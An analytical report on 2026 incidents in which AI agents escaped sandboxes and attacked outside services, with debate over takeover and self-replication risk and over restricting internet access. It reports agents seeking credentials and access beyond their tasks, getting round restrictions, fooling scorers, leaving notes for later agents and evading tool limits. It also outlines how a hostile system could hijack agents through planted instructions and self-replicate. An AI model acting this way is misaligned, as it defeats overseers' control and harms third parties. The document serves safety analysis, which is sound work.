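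The incidents on ordinary web tasks fit this explanation less well. Nobody had asked an agent to hack anything in the September run, the university case or the police case, so a filter against hacking requests would have had little to block at the start. In the university case, the agent began with a legitimate tool and attacked only when that tool failed. Checks on each action are more likely to catch this than checks on the user's request. Anthropic says its new detection and blocking tools stopped all of its October cases in testing. This is encouraging but expected, because the company already had those cases when it ran the tests.

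### Why the cases give no rate for customers

It is tempting to turn these incidents into a probability that a customer's agent will do something similar. The available fractions give wildly different answers:

| Count | Share | Why it isn't a rate for customers |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of Anthropic's 141,006 test runs | 1 in 23,500 | Cybersecurity tests, with safeguards off and false instructions; a later search found another case |
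| 10 of UK AISI's 122 runs | 8% | Cybersecurity tests, with safeguards off and no rules for the internet |
| 700 of the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board | 58% | Only agents that had already broken the rules, and they influenced one another |

The 58% figure is misleading even for ExploitGym, because OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and the 700 attackers were at most about 3.5% of them. UK AISI's 8% comes from a small sample and is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 15%. Neither test resembles everyday work such as filling in a spreadsheet.

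OpenAI measured a hundredfold reduction, but that ratio alone doesn't tell us how many incidents to expect. If the starting rate were 8%, a million such tasks would still produce about 800 incidents after the reduction, compared with one if the starting rate were 0.01%. The measurement also used ExploitGym tasks, which most customers would never assign. Developers' tests may leave out other risks that customers' agents face, such as prompt injections and badly restricted keys.

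Later disclosures have increased the number of known incidents, but they don't show how common such incidents are. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents since it began reviewing its records in July. This count of organisations doesn't distinguish an unwanted message on a wiki from a break-in, but it suggests that the first few published cases were a small part of what had happened. After the July disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned that two companies' reports did not establish a pattern across the industry. The number of reports has since grown, but it still depends heavily on which companies search their records and how thoroughly.

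No developer appears to have published the share of ordinary customer sessions in which an agent acts outside its scope. Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real cases of Claude doing more than a user wanted, but did not give the number of sessions they came from. Transcripts that users post online can't be used to estimate the share, because people mostly post the remarkable ones. Anthropic also selected 9.2 million transcripts from 481 million, but that 1.9% doesn't measure the share either, because the search picked out anything that might need closer review, and nearly all of it turned out not to be a break-in.

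A useful estimate of how often agents act without permission would come from a large random sample of customer sessions, with human reviewers checking both what the agent did and what the user had authorised. If nothing went wrong in 3,000 sessions, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a user who ran ten sessions a day would expect an incident every few months.

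## Whether such systems could help an unaligned superintelligence

None of the agents in the 2026 incidents was close to superintelligent, and the published records mostly show them trying to finish a task or fool a scorer. Some people still worry that building such agents helps an unaligned superintelligence, a worry at least as old as the dispute over WebGPT. It combines four claims, which need different kinds of support:

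| Claim | Support so far |
|---|---|
| (a) A connected, goal-trained system may itself become the dangerous one | An argument with evidence for some of its premises |
| (b) Widely deployed agents would give a later hostile system accounts, machines and helpers | Evidence that outsiders can misuse agents; argument about what a superintelligence would do with them |
| (c) Agents speed up AI research, so superintelligence arrives sooner | Measurements, many of them self-reported |
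| (d) Building agents steers the field towards AI that is harder to align | Mostly argument, with some evidence from training |

The claims can be true or false separately. For instance, (c) could hold even if every agent were perfectly obedient.

### From useful agent to dangerous one

The fear behind (a) is older than the technology. CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* quotes a 1951 speech in which the mathematician Alan Turing expected thinking machines to "outstrip our feeble powers" and eventually take control. The modern argument tries to explain why a machine would do that:

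1. Training on outcomes produces goal-directed behaviour.
2. Many different goals favour the same instrumental goals, meaning things sought because they help with almost anything, such as access, money and staying in operation.
3. Access to the internet and to computers lets a system act on those instrumental goals.
4. As systems become more capable, they outgrow the measures meant to contain them.
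5. Some of the resulting losses can't be undone.

The argument depends on all five premises. If each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that they all hold is 33%, and at 95% each it is 77%. Moderate doubts about each premise therefore lower the estimated risk considerably, but a 33% chance of an irreversible catastrophe would still be intolerable.

Experiments give good support to a weak form of **Premise 1**, that trained agents adapt to obstacles, but they don't show that these agents have lasting goals of their own. The argument may not need such goals. Anyone can turn a capable model into an agent by telling it to keep pursuing a goal with the tools it has, as noted in a reply to the essay *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*. The goal then lasts as long as the job, which may be days. The weak form doesn't explain why the agent would resist a user who cancels the job.

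**Premise 2** comes mainly from two philosophical papers. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and preserve their goals unless something counteracts these tendencies. For example, the firm owner's supplier agent can't get boxes by Friday if someone switches it off on Wednesday before it orders them, so it has a reason to stay on even though nobody told it to value its own operation. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) added that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent system wouldn't necessarily have good goals.

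Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved a version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. In a simple case, an agent can accept being switched off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among n others. If each of the n + 1 states is equally likely to be the one it values most, the chance that a far-sighted agent prefers to stay on is

n / (n + 1),

which is 75% for n = 3 and 99% for n = 99. Staying on wins because it leaves more options open, whatever the goal turns out to be.

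The theorems assume a finite environment that the agent can observe completely, certain symmetries between the options, and an agent that behaves optimally. They also consider all the ways of assigning rewards to states. The supplier agent meets hardly any of these conditions. It sees little of the computer's hidden state, makes mistakes, and has a goal that its developers and user chose. If its only goal is to place the order, it loses nothing by being switched off afterwards. Turner has since objected to people citing the result as evidence about trained models. He and Tadepalli published a version in 2022 that drops the assumption of optimal behaviour, but it still requires a decision procedure that can be redirected towards many outcomes, and its conclusion holds for most of those redirections, which may not include the ones developers choose.

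In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) examined agents with randomly chosen desires and found weaker tendencies than Bostrom described. Such agents lean towards keeping their desires, leaving less to chance and having more choices later. He found no general tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that these results give at best weak support to the case for expecting catastrophe.

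Defenders of the premise can reply that the problem can arise even if developers don't pick goals at random. Bostrom has argued that even a limited goal can justify unlimited precautions, because an agent can always make success slightly more certain by checking again or securing more resources. The incidents of 2026 also provide some evidence for the premise, since agents sought passwords, administrator rights and network connections without being asked, because these seemed useful for their tasks. But the agents gave little sign of valuing their own survival, and at Hugging Face some gave up their own chances of success to help the group. That is consistent with the theory, which holds that survival matters to such an agent only as a means, but it also means that a swarm of agents could be dangerous even if none of them protected itself.

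**Premise 3** is the least controversial, since all the outside harm in the 2026 incidents required an internet connection. A developer can object that staff can restrict access for each task and revoke it when something goes wrong, but this works only if they know what access the agent has. OpenAI's agents made their own route to the internet, and Anthropic wrongly believed that its models had no connection.

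**Premise 4** is more disputed. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) that the sandboxes' security was "extremely lax" and that the agents did what their training had rewarded. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, blames the Hugging Face attack on negligence rather than a super-capable AI. Both are probably right about that attack, so it doesn't show that competent containment fails. But containment has to work when busy people run it, and OpenAI's agents found new routes the day after staff had closed the known ones. Better models can also help defenders find gaps. Premise 4 therefore depends on whether further progress helps attackers or defenders more, which is an open question.

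**Premise 5** rests on the fact that a model's weights are a file, so deleting the original achieves nothing if unknown machines hold copies. The record so far is more reassuring. Railway recovered the data deleted at PocketOS, and the attack on Hugging Face did no known permanent damage. However, the agent at PocketOS was not trying to cause a permanent loss, and a hostile system would have a reason to look for the backups first.

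Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a stronger version of the argument in January. According to Fortune (2026), he expected computing clusters to be able to run millions of superhumanly fast AI systems by about 2027, and compared them to a country of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. He wrote that this country would have "a fairly good shot" at taking over the world if it chose to. The argument concerns premises 4 and 5. That condition leaves open premises 1 and 2, which are the subject of most of the disagreement about (a).

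### Tests of self-replication

A system that can copy itself to new machines would make premises 4 and 5 much more plausible. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues published the first substantial tests of this ability in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). They defined autonomous replication and adaptation as a system's ability to make money, buy computing power with it, install its own weights and harness on new systems, and try another strategy when one fails. They left out escaping from the developer because thieves might already have leaked the weights.

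Kinniment and colleagues built four agents from GPT-4 and an early Claude and gave them 12 tasks, most of which they considered easier than replicating in the real world. The agents completed only the easiest. In one of the hardest, an agent had to obtain a student's university password with a fake email (the student had consented, and the researchers intercepted the messages). The agent researched the wrong person, who had the same name, and based the email on what it found. The researchers had to override ten refusals in that run because they were testing the model's ability, not its willingness. They concluded that these agents were far from able to replicate, but that they couldn't rule it out for the next generation based on these tests.

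In May 2026, Palisade Research reported that newer models could do much of the work of self-replication. Euronews (2026) describes how models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba broke into computers in which Palisade had planted security flaws, copied themselves and used the copies to attack further machines. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that experts also see the models' size as an obstacle, because moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would attract attention.

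Small models weaken that objection. Compressed to four bits per parameter, as is common, a model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 15 gigabytes. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second could send it in an hour and 40 minutes, whereas a 400-gigabyte model would take almost two days. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published on 12 October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic tested whether small models could spread across cheap household devices, such as off-brand Android TV boxes. A 9-billion-parameter model got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in a simplified test.

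Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. The test was easier than the real internet because the team had removed some security measures, as The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes. The experiments also didn't show a model spreading through commercial data centres.

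Such a replicator would be slow, with a doubling time of days. 凤凰网's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026) reports that Mirai, a conventional program, infected over 65,000 internet-connected devices on its first day ten years earlier and more than 600,000 at its peak. If Mirai started from one device, it doubled every hour and a half on that first day. With a doubling time of three days, an AI replicator would need about 58 days to reach 600,000 devices, and defenders could stop its growth by cleaning about 21% of the infected devices each day. That may still be difficult when the owner of an infected TV box notices nothing and the manufacturer provides no updates.

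Security experts disagreed about how much the result matters. In Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, considered the work an interesting technical paper with more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration". Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver was more worried, because a program that improvises could break into devices its makers had never seen. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said nobody yet knows how likely this is outside the laboratory. The tests show that the ability is developing quickly, but not that a model would use it without being told to.

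### What a hostile system could take from other agents

Claim (b) doesn't require today's agents to be hostile. It assumes that a hostile system appears later and finds millions of agents already signed in to people's accounts. To make use of them, it would need to take roughly these steps:

1. *Reach the agents.* It could plant instructions on web pages or in emails that they read. Developers would look for such text and could add a filter for it once they had seen it.
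2. *Redirect them.* The best-protected models rarely obey a planted instruction, but weaker ones often do. Copies of one model also share its weaknesses, so a text that fools one copy has a good chance of fooling others.
3. *Use what they control.* This could include mailboxes, payment methods and keys to company servers. Narrow permissions and spending limits reduce what each agent can provide.
4. *Keep control.* A planted instruction usually disappears when the agent's session ends, unless the agent saves it in its notes or installs a program. An agent that works on a temporary machine loses both.
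5. *Move to independent computing power.* Most capable agents depend on a model in the developer's data centre, so the hostile system would need hardware of its own.
6. *Survive the response.* Companies would revoke keys, disconnect machines and repair the weaknesses it had used.

Researchers have seen parts of the first three steps. Planted instructions made a browser agent fetch one-time passwords, an agent in UK AISI's tests used a token belonging to another developer's agent, and OpenAI's agents used a message board to draw one another into an attack. The later steps remain mostly hypothetical. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, describes in Hürriyet Daily News one way step 5 could happen. A system could arrange to run on a cloud provider's chips, either by paying for them or by using them without the paying customer noticing.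 It could then spread by hacking more hardware or obtaining money such as Bitcoin, leaving its original developer unable to switch it off.

Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, calls the dependence on computing a "leash" that ordinary botnets (networks of hijacked devices controlled by a remote attacker) never had. He argues that the developer of a commercial model can monitor it and cut it off, while attackers who use an open model must pay for the computing themselves (Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*). Anthropic has already seen criminals switch to open models after running into Claude's safeguards. A hostile system might do the same, or use stolen hardware at someone else's expense.

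How much existing agents would help a hostile system depends on how capable it is. A weak one might fail at step 4 or 5 however many agents it could reach. A true superintelligence could presumably break into most systems directly, and ordinary botnets would already give it plenty of machines. 凤凰网 reported that in March, police in three countries acted against four botnets that had infected over 3 million devices in total. Agents would make the most difference to a system between these extremes because, unlike a hijacked security camera, they have permission to send a firm's emails, change its code and spend its money.

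### Amodei's warning about the internet

The most specific public warning of this kind is Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026 and quoted at length in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*. Amodei considered what would have happened at Hugging Face if the agents had been equally misaligned but more capable. He worried that in another 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027), progress might enable such a swarm to seize "the entire internet" through a lasting botnet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

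Amodei warned about what a swarm might be able to do, but he gave no probability that one would do it. The swarm he described was less powerful than a superintelligence. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied that he agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", but he didn't mention the botnet or the date, so his reply isn't a second forecast.

Many security experts rejected the idea of a complete takeover. Misra told CBS News that the internet consists of many networks, with equipment from different manufacturers and no central switch, and that "diversity is a defense". John Thickstun, a Cornell University computer scientist, said that agents would need scarce advanced chips and human help to get them. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive. Greg Notch of Expel, another security company, called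 a malicious swarm "far-fetched". OpenAI had switched off the Hugging Face agents' safeguards for the test, which makes them an imperfect basis for predictions.

These objections are stronger against the claim that an attack could take down the "entire" internet than against the claim that it could do "hundreds of billions" of dollars in damage. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, said that an attack needn't cover the whole internet to be a disaster. Many companies depend on the same few suppliers, even if the internet's equipment is diverse. In 2024, a faulty update from one security firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel thinks persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage by compromising a few widely used software providers.

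Zhou and Freeman's October results partly weaken the objection about chips, since cheap devices can run small models. But a model that fits on a TV box is much weaker than those that attacked Hugging Face, and a model strong enough to carry out Amodei's scenario probably wouldn't fit. For the scenario to work, small models would have to become far stronger, or the swarm would have to capture data-centre hardware, which the experiments didn't demonstrate.

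Technical failures are not evidence that the prediction is coming true. In November, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator. The homeland security secretary passed on a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible, but IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that investigations pointed to a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation.

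### Do agents bring superintelligence sooner?

The evidence for (c) is better because AI companies already use agents for their own research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the available figures. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic reported roughly a fourfold gain in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

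These figures show heavy use and probably some acceleration. Whether the acceleration would continue by itself is a separate question. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than people could design even better machines, which would cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this may not follow, because new ideas can become harder to find and research may be held up by something the machine can't speed up. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without more human labour or training compute, and they estimate that it requires

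r × a × b > 1.

- r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when a given level of ability requires less training compute. Both quantities have roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1.
- a is the proportional increase in research effort that AI provides for each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores.
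- b is the number of index points gained for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, about 6.5.

The product exceeds 1 when a is above 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. From engineers' reported gains, the team estimates that a has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, which gives a product of about 0.6. At that rate, improvements in AI speed up further research, but not enough to sustain the acceleration.

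A feedback loop below the threshold can still increase growth substantially. If these values stayed constant, the feedback would eventually multiply the growth from other sources by 1 / (1 − 0.6), or about 2.5. At 12% per point, the product would be 0.78 and the multiplier about 4.5. The team thinks the value of *a* has been rising and doesn't rule out that the loop will cross the threshold soon.

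The conclusion depends heavily on how much faster AI really makes researchers. Suppose, for illustration, that the speed-up came with a 16-point rise in the index:

| Speed-up of research | Gain per point (a) | r × a × b |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4% | 0.28 |
| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 |
| 12 times | 16% | 1.01 |

Anthropic's employees later told METR that their best internal model gave them a twelvefold gain. Taken literally, that figure might put the company at the threshold, but self-reports are unreliable and waiting for experiments limits the gain. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing for experiments rather than final training runs.

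Another estimate in the paper avoids self-reports by setting *a* equal to the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by a factor between 0.15 and 0.3. For *a* to reach 15%, that share would have to be at least 50% with the highest factor and slightly more than 100% with the lowest. The actual share is unknown and probably still much lower, though OpenAI's hundredfold increase suggests it is growing quickly.

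*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds two more factors to its model that slow self-improvement. Improvements become harder near the frontier, and each one takes time to lead to better research. If developers must train, test and deploy a new model before it helps them, even strong feedback can't make progress faster than that process allows. AI may also improve mainly at tasks that programs can check, such as making code run faster. That could speed up AI research for a while without similar gains elsewhere, but the speedup would end once the remaining work depended on something AI did badly.

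Faster AI progress doesn't by itself make a superintelligence unaligned, but it leaves less time for safety research. Agents may speed up safety research too, but they could speed up other AI research more, because it is easier to check whether a program runs faster than whether a model has safe goals. For speeding up AI research, control of files and reinforcement learning matter more than live internet access. Coding agents can run experiments inside a company's own network, so taking them off the internet would probably slow AI research only a little.

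### Is this kind of AI harder to align?

Claim (d) compares today's agents with models trained mainly to predict human text, an approach that developers largely abandoned. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* argues that they should have stayed with it. Training of this kind gives a model little incentive to exceed human ability, since it rewards sounding like people. It also gives the model no reason to plan deceptions far ahead, the essay argues, because each step only has to produce a plausible next word. A developer could still build powerful systems by combining many calls to such a model, with the intermediate reasoning written out for people to read.

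Reinforcement learning on hard problems rewards whatever plan works, including plans no human would make. It also rewards the model's written reasoning only for leading to a good result, so the reasoning may stop reflecting how the model reached its answer. The essay accepts training on human approval, on the grounds that it makes models more helpful without adding much ability.

One critic replied that reinforcement learning is riskier only because it works better. At the same level of ability, he would prefer a weaker text predictor that reasons at length in readable words to a stronger one that does everything inside the network, because people can monitor the first more easily. The essay's author answered that the comparison shouldn't hold ability fixed, since the first priority is to avoid building dangerously capable models at all. Much of the disagreement is about whether developers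 will reach a given level of ability anyway. If they will, the safest method of getting there matters most, but if they might stop short of it, a method that speeds up progress is itself a danger.

They also disagreed about how much to trust a model's written reasoning. Another participant described it as a simplified projection of what happens inside the network, and recalled an experiment in which a model trained to behave badly wrote excuses before doing so. The critic thought developers could manage this, for example by paraphrasing the reasoning during training so that it can't carry hidden messages. Another commenter worried less about rewarding models for correct answers than about rewarding them for results in the outside world. The author agreed that rewarding outside results is more dangerous and expected it to become common, and today's agents are trained this way.

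Experience since then supports parts of both positions. As the author feared, rewarding results seems to have taught some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to get round restrictions. But investigators learned much of what they know about the Hugging Face attack by reading the agents' written reasoning, which included admissions that the attack was unethical. Nobody used this reasoning to stop the attack in time.

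Nobody can settle (d) by direct comparison, because no pure text predictor has the abilities of the 2026 agents. Some of the difference may come from ability alone, since a predictor that could do the same work might find the same shortcuts. The claim that each new agent changes the direction of the whole field is even harder to test. Agents that earn money attract more investment in the same kind of training, but one commenter put the chance that humanity would stop at pure language models at about zero. If that is right, a single developer's decision to build such an agent affects when the field builds them more than whether it does.

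## Whether withholding internet access makes AI safer

Developers of connected agents have to decide how much of the internet the agents can reach, and at what stage. People in AI safety argued about this in August 2022, in the comments under Jacob Hilton's *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*. Hilton had helped build WebGPT, OpenAI's early browsing model. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, attacked the project. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, defended it and said he had told the WebGPT team early on that the case for serious risk was weak. Habryka also quoted and answered Hilton's own defence from an earlier post, *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*.

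Nobody in the exchange claimed that GPT-3, the model inside WebGPT, was dangerous with a browser. They disagreed about where such work would lead.

### Habryka's case against training on the internet

Habryka called WebGPT roughly "reinforcement learning on the internet" and thought this about the worst direction AI could take. His argument has four premises:

1. Reinforcement learning in a browser rewards a model for choosing actions that get results, so it strengthens agency.
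2. Many actions on the live internet have permanent side effects, and people can't supervise most of them.
3. Training on human approval in such a setting tends to make models more strategic, harder to understand and more likely to be deceptively aligned, which means behaving well only because this serves some other goal.
4. When a leading company publishes such work, others copy it.

He concluded that OpenAI should not push the field in this direction, however harmless its first model was.

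Christiano replied that WebGPT's training did not reward it for long-term consequences on the internet. The reward depended only on people's judgements of its answers and browsing. He was right about WebGPT, whose main results came from a version trained without reinforcement learning. His argument is much weaker for today's agents because developers reward them for results.

On the fourth premise, another participant argued that OpenAI was following the field, since Facebook's researchers had connected language models to a search engine six months earlier. But Facebook's system only received documents in response to its queries, whereas WebGPT chose which links to open.

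Habryka and Christiano also disagreed about how much of the risk from OpenAI's activities came from WebGPT. Christiano said he would see things very differently if the share were more than 0.1%. Habryka thought 1% was a more reasonable starting point, because the project occupied 4 to 5% of the research staff. They differed partly because Christiano was counting only direct risk, which he thought came overwhelmingly from training smarter models and releasing them to the public. If indirect effects counted, such as helping OpenAI to raise money, he would move his estimate towards the project's share of the company's work.

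The indirect effects may have been large. *AI Safety Concepts Writeup*, for which the science writer Chris Patrick interviewed Hilton, reports that Hilton spent the first half of 2022 on a chat version of WebGPT that eventually became ChatGPT. If so, Habryka was right that the work was close to a commercial product. But ChatGPT could not browse the web at release, so its success isn't evidence that web access itself sped up the field.

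### Hilton's case against restriction

Hilton was answering the worry that projects like WebGPT would lead to AI being "let out of the box". His argument was roughly this:

1. As models become more capable, they need less access to the outside world to cause harm.
2. Access limits therefore have to be very strict to improve safety much.
3. Very strict limits impose large costs on research.
4. Connecting models early reveals risks while the stakes are low, and gives organisations practice in dealing with them.

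He concluded that the case for withholding access was weak, though he wanted researchers to assess the risks conservatively beforehand and monitor the models.

A limit on internet access can prevent harm for a time, even if it fails once models become more capable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can do serious harm once its capability multiplied by its access reaches 20. Limiting access to 3 is enough when capability is 4, because the product is 12, but not when capability reaches 7, because the product is then 21. The limit prevented harm until then, and developers could have used that time to prepare a stricter one.

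Habryka made a similar objection. He thought even moderate restriction would help, because a model with less exposure would find it harder to build an accurate picture of the outside world and would not learn tricks for manipulating people. The effect is probably smaller than it sounds, because language models already learn a lot about the world from their training text. A model without access still misses practice at acting on real websites and seeing how people respond.

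Habryka also found the third premise unconvincing. Hilton seemed to him to admit that safety required strict limits but refuse to make the sacrifices they involved. He added that avoiding such research would mean giving up little, since hardly anyone else was training models directly on the internet. Facebook's project supports this point, since its models worked with stored copies of web pages.

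He agreed with much of the fourth premise, but wanted strong safeguards and a clear statement that this kind of research should soon stop. Another commenter under Hilton's post objected that AI systems may look fine while they are weak and go wrong only when they are powerful, in which case early failures won't include the ones that matter most. Somebody replied that there are always precursors. The first Moon landing succeeded at the first attempt, but only after many attempts at similar things. How much early exposure teaches depends on how closely the early failures resemble the later ones and how much time remains to apply the lessons. Hilton thought his research programme made most sense if AI that could transform society was about 10 to 40 years away and arrived gradually.

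### Christiano's trade between intelligence and access

Christiano went further than Hilton and argued that withholding access could make AI more dangerous:

1. Most of the catastrophic risk comes from models that work in ways people don't understand or that are deceptively aligned, and making models smarter increases it.
2. Access makes a model more useful, so a developer who withholds it needs a smarter model to do the same work.
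3. A model smart enough to be dangerous with internet access could probably do harm without it, for instance through its role in improving the company's own AI.

A less intelligent model with more access is therefore safer than a smarter one with less. Christiano also worried that people who trusted the isolation would accept stronger models inside it, making a single leak catastrophic.

The conclusion depends on how risk grows with capability and with access. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model's usefulness is its capability multiplied by its access, and a developer needs a usefulness of 12.

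| | Capability 3, access 4 | Capability 6, access 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 12 | 12 |
| Risk, if it equals capability² + access | 13 | 38 |
| Risk, if it equals capability + access² | 19 | 10 |
| Risk, if it equals capability × access | 12 | 12 |

The first formula is Christiano's case, in which more access is the safer way to make a model useful. Under the second, more capability is the safer way. Under the third, trading capability for access doesn't change the risk, and the developer can reduce it only by accepting a less useful system. Even under the first formula, more access isn't always safer. A model with a capability of 1 and access of 12 also has a risk of 13, and the risk is lowest at a capability of about 1.8 and access of about 6.6.

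Researchers could find out which case holds by giving successive models the same access and measuring the expected harm, then giving one model several levels of access and measuring it again. In this example, 10% more capability and 10% more access add equally to usefulness. If the extra capability adds more expected harm than the extra access, Christiano is right, at least for models about that capable.

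There is some evidence for the first half of this test. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of a sandbox, while a newer one often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside it. The risk therefore rose without anybody granting more access, although OpenAI attributes the behaviour to persistence, which isn't quite the same as intelligence. Newer models aren't always worse, since in the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed that month, its newest model was the one that stopped by itself. No developer appears to have published the second half of the test, in which the same model works with different levels of access.

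OpenAI seems to have assumed something closer to the third formula when it chose what to monitor. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company had concentrated on work that could combine advanced capabilities with tools, sensitive systems and network access. That choice is sensible, since the break-ins of 2026 required both skill and a connection, but it gives no reason to prefer one side of Christiano's trade over the other.

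One participant objected that intelligence isn't a single quantity. A developer might prefer a model that is very good at its task and ignorant of much else, and withholding internet access is one way to keep it ignorant. The usefulness and risk formulas in the table would then refer to different capabilities. The objection works well for a model that only designs proteins, but less well for programming agents, because the skill that makes them useful also lets them break into servers.

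A bigger problem is that the trade assumes a fixed amount of usefulness, while developers have increased both capability and access since 2022. Suppose a model has a capability of 6 and access of 8. Its risk is 44 under the first formula and 70 under the second. Reducing its access to 2 lowers these to 38 and 10. Once the model exists, withholding access reduces the risk under either formula, though by much less under Christiano's. His argument counts against withholding access only if the developer then makes up for the lost usefulness by training an even smarter model.

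### Hilton's bright line

Although Hilton thought the case for restriction weak, he said developers should think carefully before training models on "tasks that actually require real-world side effects". The text assistant he hoped to build would not be trained on such tasks. The word "require" matters because a task may allow side effects without requiring them.

| Training task | Requires a real-world side effect? | Could have one? |
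|---|---|---|
| Buy an item in an isolated, simulated shop | No | Only if the agent gets out |
| Send a test email to a mailbox on the same isolated network | No | Only if the agent gets out |
| Send a test email to a colleague's ordinary mailbox | Yes | Yes |
| Answer a question by searching the live web | No | Yes |
| Persuade real suppliers to lower their prices | Yes | Yes |

A simulated shop is therefore not across the line, but a test email is if it reaches a colleague's real mailbox, even when the colleague has agreed to receive it. That seems too strict, but an exception for harmless effects would require somebody to judge which effects are harmless, and a bright line is useful because it avoids that judgment.

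The last row shows why Hilton's line is reasonable. If the reward depends on what real suppliers do, training strengthens whatever works on them, including lies and threats. Using a simulated supplier would protect real ones during training, but the agent could still learn to lie, so keeping to that line doesn't guarantee a safe model.

The fourth row is the weak point, because Hilton's own example of what could go wrong involves a task on the permitted side of his line. In his interview for *AI Safety Concepts Writeup*, he took the WebGPT paper's worry about edits to Wikipedia further. If developers stopped a future "GPT-10" from making such edits, it might break into Wikipedia's servers, and eventually it might seek power over people to make sure of their approval. The task in this example is only to answer a question, which requires no side effects.

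Nearly all the incidents of 2026 happened during tasks that did not require side effects in the outside world. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had to find a flag inside a sandbox, and the agent that got online in September had to identify a person. Both tasks could be solved, or were supposed to be solvable, without affecting anything outside. A stricter rule would forbid training wherever outside side effects are possible, even if the task does not require them. It would have ruled out WebGPT, which followed live links. OpenAI has since adopted something close to this rule for its most advanced models. According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026), the company now requires that the limits on an agent's access hold even when the agent makes sustained, sophisticated attempts to get past them.

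### How the arguments have held up

Of the three, Habryka has the strongest claim to have been right about training. As he predicted, developers took up reinforcement learning on web tasks, though nobody can show how much of this was due to WebGPT. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to get round restrictions while they were still in training, and Anthropic found that some of its training environments had rewarded this behavior. Habryka also warned that many safety plans depend on resetting AI systems so that they keep no long-term memory, and that this becomes nearly impossible if the systems can use the internet. OpenAI's agents left notes for one another in a software package store and on public websites, where later agents could read them. His fear of deceptive alignment remains largely untested. The agents at Hugging Face planned to fool a scorer, but they wrote the plan down in reasoning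 that people could read.

Hilton and Christiano were right that partial restriction protects less as models improve. OpenAI had disabled the internet for some tasks but left the package store open, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents that escaped in July hacked four other services as well as Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a milder case, in which Claude used URL shorteners to get around limits in its page-fetching tool. But these failures of partial restriction also support strict restriction, so they are better evidence for Hilton's first premise than for his conclusion.

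His conclusion now depends mainly on cost. OpenAI said in August that securing its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". One of its security engineers wrote anonymously in September that thousands of researchers build, change and test the training environments, which need many different tools and resources. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, thought that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving the research teams into them. He doubted that the safety benefit would justify this for a company that did it alone.

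Adler described a complete separation. A company can instead let its staff connect from outside while blocking every route from the agents to the internet, and give the agents stored web pages to practise on. This is much cheaper, and OpenAI now says the internet isn't needed for training or for most testing. Hilton was therefore right that strict limits are expensive but probably wrong that the expense is hard to justify, at least for models as capable as today's. The cheaper method relies on the blocks working, because the network is still connected to the outside.

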